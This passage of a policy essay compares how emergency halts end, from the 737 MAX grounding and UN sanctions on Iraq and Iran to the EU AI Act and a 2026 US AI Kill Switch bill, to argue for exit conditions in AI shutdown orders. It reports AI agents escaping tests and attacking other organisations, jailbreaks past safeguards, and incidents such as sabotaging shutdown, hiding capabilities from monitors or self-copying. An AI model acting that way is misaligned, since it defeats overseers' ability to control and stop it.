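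The drilling companies at least knew that the existing order would end by 30 November, although Salazar reserved the right to issue another. The deadline probably also put pressure on his officials, who had to finish a report and new rules before then. But reaching that date would not show that blowout preventers worked. Salazar's decision to end the halt early was better grounded in safety, though he made it while the cause was still under investigation. If he had first required a full account of the cause, as the FAA in effect did with the MAX, drilling would have stopped for longer.

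### Where AI differs

The FAA could demand proof of a repair because it knew what had gone wrong. Engineers traced the MAX's fault to one sensor input and changed the software that relied on it. Anthropic could likewise filter out the one jailbreak that Amazon reported, but the wider worry is that there are other ways past the safeguards, and nobody can fix that by finding and replacing a faulty part.

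The FAA also had a certification standard for deciding when repairs were sufficient. An airliner must be able to survive any single failure, and any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether a filter that blocks 99% of attempts at one jailbreak is good enough, and the AI rules that Perez surveyed don't provide one. Such a standard would be harder to write for AI than for aviation. Two sensors seldom fail together by chance, and engineers can estimate the odds, but someone attacking a model looks for unlikely combinations on purpose and can publish any that work.

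The FAA had simulators, test pilots and decades of practice, yet it had certified the original MAX and defended it until most of its foreign counterparts had grounded it. That made review by the independent board and foreign regulators especially important. The US government had also reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release, and it then relied on its own Commerce Department to test the repair. An outside laboratory would have been a useful check on both the government and Anthropic.

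AI systems are easier to repair than aircraft in one respect. Airlines had to rewire and test each MAX individually, whereas a developer that hasn't released its model's weights can install a new filter for every customer at once, though a faulty filter would reach them all just as quickly.

A halted AI model may have more in common with the rigs of 2010, when officials had to act before they understood the cause. Salazar accepted that a blowout preventer might fail, and also asked whether companies could contain the blowout if it did. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show in an exercise that it can detect a new jailbreak and cut off the people using it within hours. The regulator should see the developer do this before lifting the suspension, to avoid repeating Salazar's decision to let drilling resume partly on the basis of a containment system that the oil companies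 had not yet built.

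## International mandates: sanctions on Iraq and Iran, force in Libya

Salazar could end his drilling moratorium on his own, but the UN Security Council usually needs a new vote to lift sanctions or withdraw permission to use force, and the states voting may want different things by then. If they cannot agree, the side that favors the default gets its way. Sanctions on Iraq continued by default, so the United States could keep them in place for years against the wishes of other members. Under the 2015 Iran deal, the Council lifted sanctions but arranged for them to return after a complaint unless it voted otherwise, so that Russia or China could not veto their return.

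### Iraq and the reverse veto

A UN Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade with Iraq and had no end date. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991. The sanctions remained in force because lifting them required another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

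The lawyer David Caron called this problem the *reverse veto* in 1993, meaning that one permanent member can stop the Council from ending a measure, not just from starting one. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the law professor Jean Galbraith points out that this benefits the states that most favour the existing resolution, especially if they control how it is carried out. Unlike the Entity List committee, the Council uses the same voting rule to impose and to lift sanctions, yet one permanent member can keep a country under sanctions that the other fourteen members would no longer impose.

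The Security Council did try to define when sanctions on Iraq would end. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The Council would also review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days. But neither the condition nor the reviews could end the sanctions without the permanent members' consent. If a review ended in disagreement, the sanctions continued.

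The terms were also vague. The reviews covered Iraq's compliance with other relevant resolutions, and some members thought these included Resolution 688, on the Iraqi government's treatment of its own people. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, noted that Resolution 688 had no precise criteria for compliance and argued that this ambiguity gave each permanent member a reverse veto. The veto itself came from the voting rule, but the ambiguity gave them a respectable reason to use it.

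According to Galbraith, the United States used its reverse veto to prevent any easing of the sanctions. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which left Iraq with little assurance that compliance would be rewarded. American-led inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had hidden so much and kept such poor records that nobody could certify this at the time, so part of the exit condition was met for years without helping to end the sanctions.

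The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government. Galbraith adds that the reverse veto also protected the Council's resolutions on the first Gulf war from repeal, and the United States cited those resolutions as a legal justification for the invasion. If the Council's 1990 permission to use force had included an end date, that argument would have been much harder to make.

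### Giving someone else the power to end a measure

Caron proposed that a resolution should set its own voting rule for ending it, such as a large majority of the Council with no veto. The Council has more often used sunset clauses. In 2001, it imposed certain sanctions on Liberia for one year and said it would consider Liberia's compliance when deciding whether to extend them. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions to continue then had to win a second vote and could not keep them in place just by vetoing a resolution to end them.

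Galbraith prefers what she calls a *trigger termination*, a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution, and she thinks the Council uses it too little. Unlike a sunset clause, which takes effect only on a set date, a trigger can take effect at any time. Its drafters have to choose who may invoke it, what standard that person or state must apply, and how long the resolution lasts afterwards.

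In two early examples, the UN Security Council tied the end of sanctions to a report from the Secretary-General. In November 1995 the Council decided that sanctions in the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed period after he reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. They signed within weeks. In 1999 it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him. This condition was just as precise, but it became impossible to meet when bin Laden died in 2011. A condition that names one person or AI model needs a fallback in case the person dies or the developer retires the model.

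### How Resolution 2231 reversed the default

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in July 2015 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Council would end the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. For the states most worried about cheating, the problem was that a Russian or Chinese veto could stop the Council from restoring the sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

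The negotiators solved this by changing the question on which the Council would vote. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the procedure:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
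3. The Council votes within thirty days of the complaint.
4. Unless it adopts the resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Since the vote is on keeping the relief, a veto brings the sanctions back. The United Kingdom alone could have restored them over the objections of the other fourteen members. The complaining state could also stop the process by telling the Council that the issue had been resolved. The deal's own dispute procedure takes up to 35 days and comes before any complaint to the Council, so Galbraith puts the minimum for the whole process at 65 days.

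The snapback clause was hard on Iran, which could lose its sanctions relief because one government believed it had cheated. Galbraith considers the clause lawful but says that its protection against arbitrary use leaves "little room to spare". For most future resolutions, she would require more than one state to invoke such a clause, but she thinks the low threshold was important to reaching the Iran deal. A government that can quickly restore sanctions risks less by lifting them, so a snapback may make relief possible even though it weakens the target's confidence that the relief will last.

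The resolution partly protected companies that had relied on the relief. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed beforehand if the work was consistent with the deal and the earlier resolutions. Customers of Fable 5 had no comparable protection when Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose his licence requirement.

Iran's other protection was an end date. Unless the sanctions had already returned, Resolution 2231 would terminate on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The old sanctions would then be permanently gone, and the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file.

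### The 2025 snapback

The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and weapons use roughly 90%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, so nobody outside Iran could verify where its most enriched uranium was.

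France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, sent their complaint on 28 August. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, the E3 wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, and a complaint sent on 28 August would take effect on the evening of 27 September in New York. The presidency had mattered in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. The Council's president declined to take the matter further because most members rejected the American claim.

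The expiry date would have forced the E3 to act soon even with a friendly Security Council president. Under the resolution, only restored sanctions could cancel the expiry. On a plain reading, if the E3 had complained after about the middle of September, Resolution 2231 would have terminated before the thirty-day period ended, and they would have lost the snapback permanently.

The E3 first offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and resumed talks with the United States. They said that Iran had not taken up the offer, but they remained willing to negotiate during the thirty days.

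On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo that, according to Russia, covered every nuclear facility in the country. Russia and China argued that Iran had made serious progress and deserved more time. France replied that Iran still had not resumed cooperation or disclosed the whereabouts of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and France disagreed over whether a signed commitment was enough or Iran had to fulfil it first.

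France's position was reasonable, since signing the Cairo agreement did not establish where the uranium was. But inspectors would have needed time to test the agreement, and the E3 had left only eighteen days between the signing and the return of sanctions. They couldn't pause the process either. If they had withdrawn the complaint on 27 September and found in October that Iran was stalling, a second complaint would have run past the resolution's expiry date. Withdrawing the first complaint would have meant giving up the snapback for good, unless the Council also voted to extend the resolution.

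The Council voted twice. On 19 September, the president's draft to continue the relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members voted against it, so the E3 did not need their vetoes. On 26 September, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, again by nine votes to four. Several members, including Slovenia and Sierra Leone, objected that the extension asked Iran for no concrete steps. The E3 had also proposed an extension, but with conditions, which the Russian and Chinese proposal lacked. Because no extension was agreed, the default applied, which favoured the E3.

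If the drafters had let a complaint suspend the expiry for, say, ninety days, the E3 could have waited to see whether inspectors were given access. Iran might have objected in 2015 that this let its opponents prolong the restrictions whenever they liked. Allowing only one such suspension would have answered most of that objection.

### Sanctions without a committee

After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran had argued in July that the E3 had broken their commitments under the deal and so could no longer use its procedures. Russia added that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. The E3 had started that procedure in January 2020 and later suspended it, so whether they skipped it is open to dispute.

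States have disagreed since 18 October 2025 about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force, as Security Council Report (2026) describes. China, Russia and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 expired that day and that the last of the old sanctions ended with it. The E3 and their allies maintain that the sanctions had already returned in September and that only the paragraphs suspending them expired.

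The design of the snapback helped cause this dispute. Because the sanctions could return without a vote in favour, the Council never adopted a decision confirming their return. The negotiators also named nobody to rule on whether a complaint was valid, and the American attempt in 2020 later showed that states would argue about it. Galbraith's higher threshold might not have prevented the dispute, since three states made the 2025 complaint together.

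Enforcement has suffered most, because the old sanctions relied on a committee of Council members and a panel of experts who investigated violations, and restoring both required new agreements. In March 2026, two weeks into an American war on Iran, the Council voted 11–2 to hear a briefing about the committee (Reuters, *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program*, 2026). Russia and China could not veto the briefing because the vote was procedural, but the committee approves its reports by consensus, and they objected to the US draft (Security Council Report, 2026).

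Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel in April. In September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, though it had eleven votes in favour. The committee still had no chair by then and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). But Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions remained "fully in force".

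Countries can therefore choose which account to follow. A US government editorial carried by VOA accuses Russia of breaching the restored sanctions by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, but in Russia's view no UN sanctions were in force. The snapback let the United States and its allies claim a legal duty that they could not have created by an ordinary vote. However, two permanent members used the committee to regain much of the power to obstruct that the procedure had taken from them in the Council. A snapback clause in an AI suspension order should restore the inspectors and their access to the developer's systems, and name the court that decides whether the regulator used the clause properly.

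### Force in Libya

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised states to use force in Libya. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. States could take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but the Council excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". The Council set no end date and did not specify what would show that civilians were safe.

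NATO, which soon took command of the bombing, set its own conditions for stopping. On 14 April its foreign ministers said operations would continue until attacks on civilians had ended, Gaddafi's forces had verifiably returned to their bases, and aid could reach everyone who needed it. At almost the same time, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that NATO must keep operating for as long as Gaddafi was in power. Gaddafi could have met the ministers' conditions and stayed in office, but if he believed the three leaders, he had no reason to try.

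NATO's defenders argued that civilians could not be safe under Gaddafi after he had sent his army against them, so removing him fell within the mandate's stated purpose. This argument has some merit, since his forces kept shelling Misrata for weeks. It is weaker for the later campaign, when NATO struck government forces while rebels besieged Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, and endangered people there themselves. If an authority can define its purpose as removing whatever might cause the harm, its mandate has almost no limit.

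The limit on means worked better because people could check it. No foreign army occupied Libya, though Qatar acknowledged in October that it had sent hundreds of soldiers to help the rebels. Qatar could plausibly say they were not an occupation force.

Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October, and a week later the Council voted to end its authorisation on the last day of the month. Britain, France or the United States could have blocked an earlier end, because the reverse veto applies to permission for force as well as to sanctions. A trigger would have been hard to negotiate. Galbraith suggests that states wanting to intervene may prefer to claim another legal basis rather than accept a resolution that one opponent can cancel. She also warns that if a trigger gave these states sixty days' notice, they might sharply increase their attacks to finish in time. A sunset clause could create the same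 incentive, which makes it riskier for bombing than for a trade ban.

China and Russia thought that NATO had misused the resolution, and Galbraith notes that this influenced their later votes on Syria. The interveners achieved their aim in Libya, but in doing so they helped make the Council less likely to agree to protect civilians in Syria. If a regulator stretches a narrow shutdown order, legislators or courts may similarly be less willing to allow the next one.

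In November 2011 Brazil proposed principles that it called "responsibility while protecting". States would use force only as a last resort, do as little harm as possible, and stay within the purpose the Council had approved. The Council would monitor how they interpreted its resolutions and hold them to account. Several Western governments suspected that Brazil wanted to make intervention slower and harder, particularly because it had initially suggested that states exhaust peaceful means in a fixed order. Brazil later softened that point, but the Council did not adopt the proposal as a standing rule.

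Regular reports to the Council would have forced NATO to explain publicly how each phase of the bombing protected civilians. But the reports would not have stopped the bombing, because Brazil did not propose changing the voting rules, and the states carrying out the bombing could still have vetoed a resolution to end it.

### The EU's six-month renewals

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, by contrast, lapse after six months unless all 27 governments agree to renew them, so any one government can end them by refusing. Hungary held up the renewal in January 2025 until the European Commission gave it a statement on the security of its energy supplies. The renewals make governments reconsider the sanctions, but governments have also used them to demand something unrelated.

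They could encourage Russia to wait for one government to refuse to renew the sanctions. But the governments had renewed the main economic sanctions every time for more than a decade, so Russia probably had little reason to expect a refusal.

The risk was greater for about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets that the EU had immobilised after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments could restore a trade ban that lapsed for a week with limited damage, but if the assets were free for a week, Russia could move them out of reach. On 12 December 2025 the EU therefore banned their transfer, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, under a treaty article for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. The ban needs no periodic renewal, and the assets stay where they are until enough governments vote to release them.

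Hungary called this an unlawful way around the unanimity rule. Whether or not it was lawful, changing the default was sensible for an asset that the EU could not recover. The same reasoning would support having an order that stops a developer from publishing dangerous model weights continue unless ended, and having an order that only suspends access lapse unless renewed.

The exit condition gives Russia little reason to stop fighting. EU leaders have said that the Russian assets should stay immobilised until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine for the damage. In February 2025, the Ukrainian government, the World Bank, the EU and the UN put the cost of reconstruction at $524 billion, more than twice the value of the assets, so Russia would lose money by paying that bill to get them back. The condition makes more sense as a way of holding the assets as security for Ukraine's claim.

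### Evidence from the sanctions dataset

The sanctions on Iraq, Iran and Russia are well known partly because they lasted so long, so they are a poor guide to how sanctions usually end. The *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2022) covers a much larger sample. It includes all the sanctions that the EU, the UN, the United States and regional organisations imposed between 1990 and 2018, along with those already in place in 1990 (Grauvogel, Attia and Valencia, 2024).

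Attia and Grauvogel worked from the official documents that impose, change and lift sanctions, whereas earlier datasets relied on media reports. They recorded whether each measure had an expiry date, provisions for review, or stated requirements for ending it, and they tracked gradual easing as well as final removal. They treated each sender's sanctions against the same country as a separate case, so one can compare an EU measure that has an expiry date with an American one that doesn't.

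*The Termination of International Sanctions*, from the German research institute GIGA, gives a preliminary count of almost 400 sanctions cases, of which more than 74% had ended by 2018. Most sanctions therefore end, but the figure does not separate those that had sunset clauses or stated requirements from those that had neither. The endings include sanctions that senders abandoned as failures, and the total includes measures imposed shortly before 2018, which had barely had time to end.

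Even a direct comparison could mislead, because governments are more likely to put a sunset clause, or expiry date, on sanctions that they expect to be short. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of 100 mild disputes and 40 of 100 bitter ones end within five years, with or without a sunset clause. If governments put clauses on the sanctions in 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the bitter ones, 80% of the sanctions with a clause would end within five years, compared with 50% of those without one, even though the clauses had no effect. A fair test has to compare disputes of similar severity and distinguish sunset clauses that governments routinely renew from those they let run out.

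The count also cannot show whether a stated requirement makes a target comply. A sender may drop its sanctions because they cost too much, because a new government takes office on either side, or because it wants the target's help with something else. GIGA's researchers therefore reject the assumption that sanctions end when the reasons for imposing them disappear, and the diplomatic removals from the Entity List support their view.

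The political scientist Clara Portela writes in *Termination of sanctions* (Portela, 2025) that the Security Council's sunset clauses have made sanctions easier to end and have calmed fears that they would last forever, though this is her judgement and not a statistical estimate. She adds that those who impose sanctions often keep some measures in place after the crisis is over or they have achieved their main aims, and she links this to the lack of rules on when to ease or lift sanctions. An AI regulator could avoid this by giving every part of an order its own exit condition, so that a reporting duty or a ban on foreign staff does not outlast the suspension it was meant to support.

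## Laws and bills that let governments halt AI systems

A law that lets a government order a shutdown can also establish in advance how the shutdown will end. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, specifies how an order begins and how a company may object, but not how long the order lasts. California officials proposed a duty to lift an order once the danger has passed. The European Union sets deadlines for reviewing a restriction, and a US air pollution law ends an emergency order after 60 days unless the government goes to court.

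| Law or proposal | What allows a measure | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A serious incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security or a court | The order continues |
| California's proposal | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | A duty to rescind once the danger has passed | The order continues |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | A risky AI system breaks the Act | Compliance, or a finding that the measure was unjustified | The measure continues and spreads to other EU countries |
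| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds action against a general-purpose model necessary | No end stated; binding commitments can prevent the measure | The measure continues |
| China's Emergency Response Law | A sudden event that threatens serious harm to society | A duty to stop once the threat is under control | Measures continue until the government ends them |
| US Clean Air Act, section 303 | Imminent and substantial danger from pollution | 60 days | The order lapses unless the agency has sued |

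### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system.

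He then asked what was missing in the cases where someone could have stopped it. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous.

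The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems. The database collects harms, so it is unlikely to include systems that people stopped in time, and early news reports may omit later shutdowns. The figure also covers only whether a stop occurred, so it is no evidence of whether stops last too long. Fixing the protocol in advance kept Perez from adjusting his categories to suit his argument. Using two models guards against the quirks of one, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

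Perez's survey covers forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None specifies when a system may resume, or fully explains how to coordinate a stop and what to preserve. One South Korean law, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of information services, but only if an agency requests it.

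Perez blames the idea of a kill switch for making stopping an AI system look like an engineering problem. Engineers can build a switch without deciding who may turn the system back on.

### How an order would begin under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A draft of the bill dated 13 July would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, the power to halt AI systems. It covers a system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

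The Secretary may issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
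- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could therefore act on a loss of control that hurt nobody, but not on an ordinary accident that killed nine people and did little damage. The incident must already have happened, which is a strict requirement for a power meant to prevent catastrophes. However, the definition of loss of control is broad enough to include many early warnings, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission.

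The bill would probably not have covered the events that made shutdown powers a public issue in 2026. The June order against Anthropic was based on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain its models, which is not a covered incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The bill would not cover a model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone, even if a lawyer successfully argued that agents attacking another company's computers are no longer in a test.

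### No way to ask for release

After an incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This can mean blocking particular accounts, ending all user access, stopping the model from producing output, or shutting the system down. The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, including slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. When it writes those requirements, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

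The company must preserve the model weights so that the shutdown can be reversed. It must also preserve the system's *telemetry*, the records of its operation, so that investigators can work out what went wrong. Nobody can judge a repair without knowing this. The company must notify its users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks by audit, inspection or other means.

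The draft sets deadlines for challenging a shutdown order. Suppose the Secretary orders Larkspur, the fictional company from the first section, to shut down an AI agent on 1 March because the agent disabled its own monitoring. Larkspur has 48 hours, until 3 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not pause the order. If Larkspur files on the last day, the Secretary must answer by 8 March, and the request counts as refused if no answer comes. Larkspur also has until 30 April, 60 days after the order began, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

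In May, Larkspur's engineers finish a repair and an outside laboratory confirms that it works. The deadline for petitioning the Secretary passed two months ago, and the deadline for going to court has passed too. Larkspur can still write to the Secretary, who can presumably withdraw the order. But the draft does not specify what Larkspur must prove or require the Secretary to reply.

Both kinds of appeal test whether the Secretary was right to issue the order in March, not whether it is still needed in May. The draft ties proportionality to the incident that prompted the order, so even after the repair, Larkspur would have difficulty arguing that the shutdown is disproportionate because the danger is no longer immediate. If Larkspur trusts its repair and restores the agent anyway, it risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which could reach $1 billion after 50 days.

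Treating silence as a refusal is reasonable during the first week, when officials may still be trying to find out whether the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The agent should not go back online because a petition went unanswered. The rule also prevents the Secretary from stalling a petition indefinitely. The rule would be much less reasonable for a petition that arrives months later with evidence of a repair. Congress could let a company file such a petition at any time and require an answer within a few weeks. If the Secretary did not respond, the case would go to an independent panel that had to decide it, so neither side could win by default.

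In the required report to Congress, the Secretary must explain the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and which company is subject to them, but need not state what would end the order. The draft also sets no deadline for the report. Requiring the report to include an exit condition would add little work for the department and would let Congress ask later why an order was still in force after its condition had been met.

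### The bill's prospects and its rivals

In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him a say over the House's agenda from January, when his party takes the majority. If the bill does not pass before the session ends, he will have to reintroduce it and could add an exit condition.

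By then it may be competing with a SAFE AI Act, which three other House members, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, outlined on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the outline includes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article, from a site for risk managers, objects that such phrases call for judgement and do not identify evidence that would justify an order. The same vagueness would make it hard to decide when to lift an order, since an official who cannot specify what makes a model an immediate danger will struggle to specify what would make it safe.

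The other main bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with oversight of AI developers. As introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws. She might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original wording did not clearly cover a state's power to shut down a model, but it could have blocked the reports and audits that officials would need to use that power well.

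### California's duty to lift an order

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. He changed course in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts. Its recommendations include an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

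Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, describes the other terms. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

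The developer would get the first chance to contain the problem. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could use its power when a company refuses to act. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds cases in which the company is unable to act. A developer could therefore avoid an order by dealing with the fault quickly. The state would need to set a deadline, because a company can appear to be acting for weeks without containing anything.

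California's proposal improves on the federal bill because it would let officials act before a catastrophe and would require them to end a shutdown. A developer kept offline after the danger had passed could ask a court to enforce that duty. Under the federal bill, the developer would first have to argue that proportionality implies such a duty.

But "imminent danger" is an awkward test for ending a shutdown. Larkspur's agent poses little immediate danger once it is offline, so if officials applied the test literally, they would have to restore it the next morning with its fault intact. They would presumably, and sensibly, ask instead whether the danger would return if the agent came back. That would require evidence of a repair or of better safeguards, so a bill based on the report should specify who must produce the evidence and who will judge it.

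The requirement to use the least restrictive measure could help if it applied for as long as an order was in force. Officials might start with a full shutdown, then let the agent answer questions without internet access once they had confirmed that this restriction was enough. If the requirement applied only on the first day, it would let officials keep a harsh measure in place after a milder one became sufficient. The federal bill would give the Secretary even more freedom, because several measures of differing severity can all be proportionate to the same incident.

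Developers would also have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Al Bayan reports that independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. It adds that the report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on outside servers. The state could stop a company from hosting such a model, but it could not stop everyone who had a copy from doing so.

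The report had no legal force. State legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". How and when a developer gets its model back will depend on whether any resulting law turns the general duty to rescind into a procedure.

### Corrective measures under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems much as European law treats unsafe products. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days and may be shorter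 under other product laws.

A company can therefore avoid a ban by complying, and compliance is also the natural condition for ending one. The company has a published standard to meet, as Boeing did when it repaired the 737 MAX. Article 80 applies a similar procedure to systems that a company has wrongly classified as not high-risk. Under Article 82, however, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The company must then remove the risk, and no general standard defines how much may remain.

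If the company does not fix the system in time, the authority must impose provisional measures, such as a national ban or a recall, and notify the other EU countries and the European Commission. They normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere in the EU must restrict the system too, so a provisional ban in one country can become a lasting ban across the EU.

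If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide whether the measure is justified, normally within six months of the notification. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the country must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three months become 30 days and the six months become 60 days.

These deadlines are review points with a named body, but they come early and concern whether the first authority was right. Article 79 does not require another review a year later, when the company may have fixed its system. The company has a right to be heard before a measure is taken, with at least ten working days to respond. If the authority must act urgently, it must hear the company afterwards and promptly review its decision.

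Perez criticises the AI Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The criticism is fair when applied to the rule that high-risk systems must have a stop button or similar procedure, and to the duty of organisations using such systems to suspend them when they see a risk. It is too harsh when applied to Article 79, which clearly identifies the authority and requires an evaluation first, although Perez is right that the Article 79 procedure has no proper test for resumption.

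The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to establish how it will use them.

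Article 93 also includes an unusually clear way to settle a case. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". For example, if the Commission were considering restricting a model that helps people attack power grids, the developer could promise to block such requests, test the filter every month with an outside laboratory, and report failures within two days. If the Commission accepted, the developer would know exactly what it had to do to keep the model on the market.

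Anthropic's June 2026 settlement with the US government gave it no such certainty, but a European developer has to settle before the Commission acts. Article 93 does not provide for lifting an existing restriction in exchange for commitments, although the Commission could probably accept them informally.

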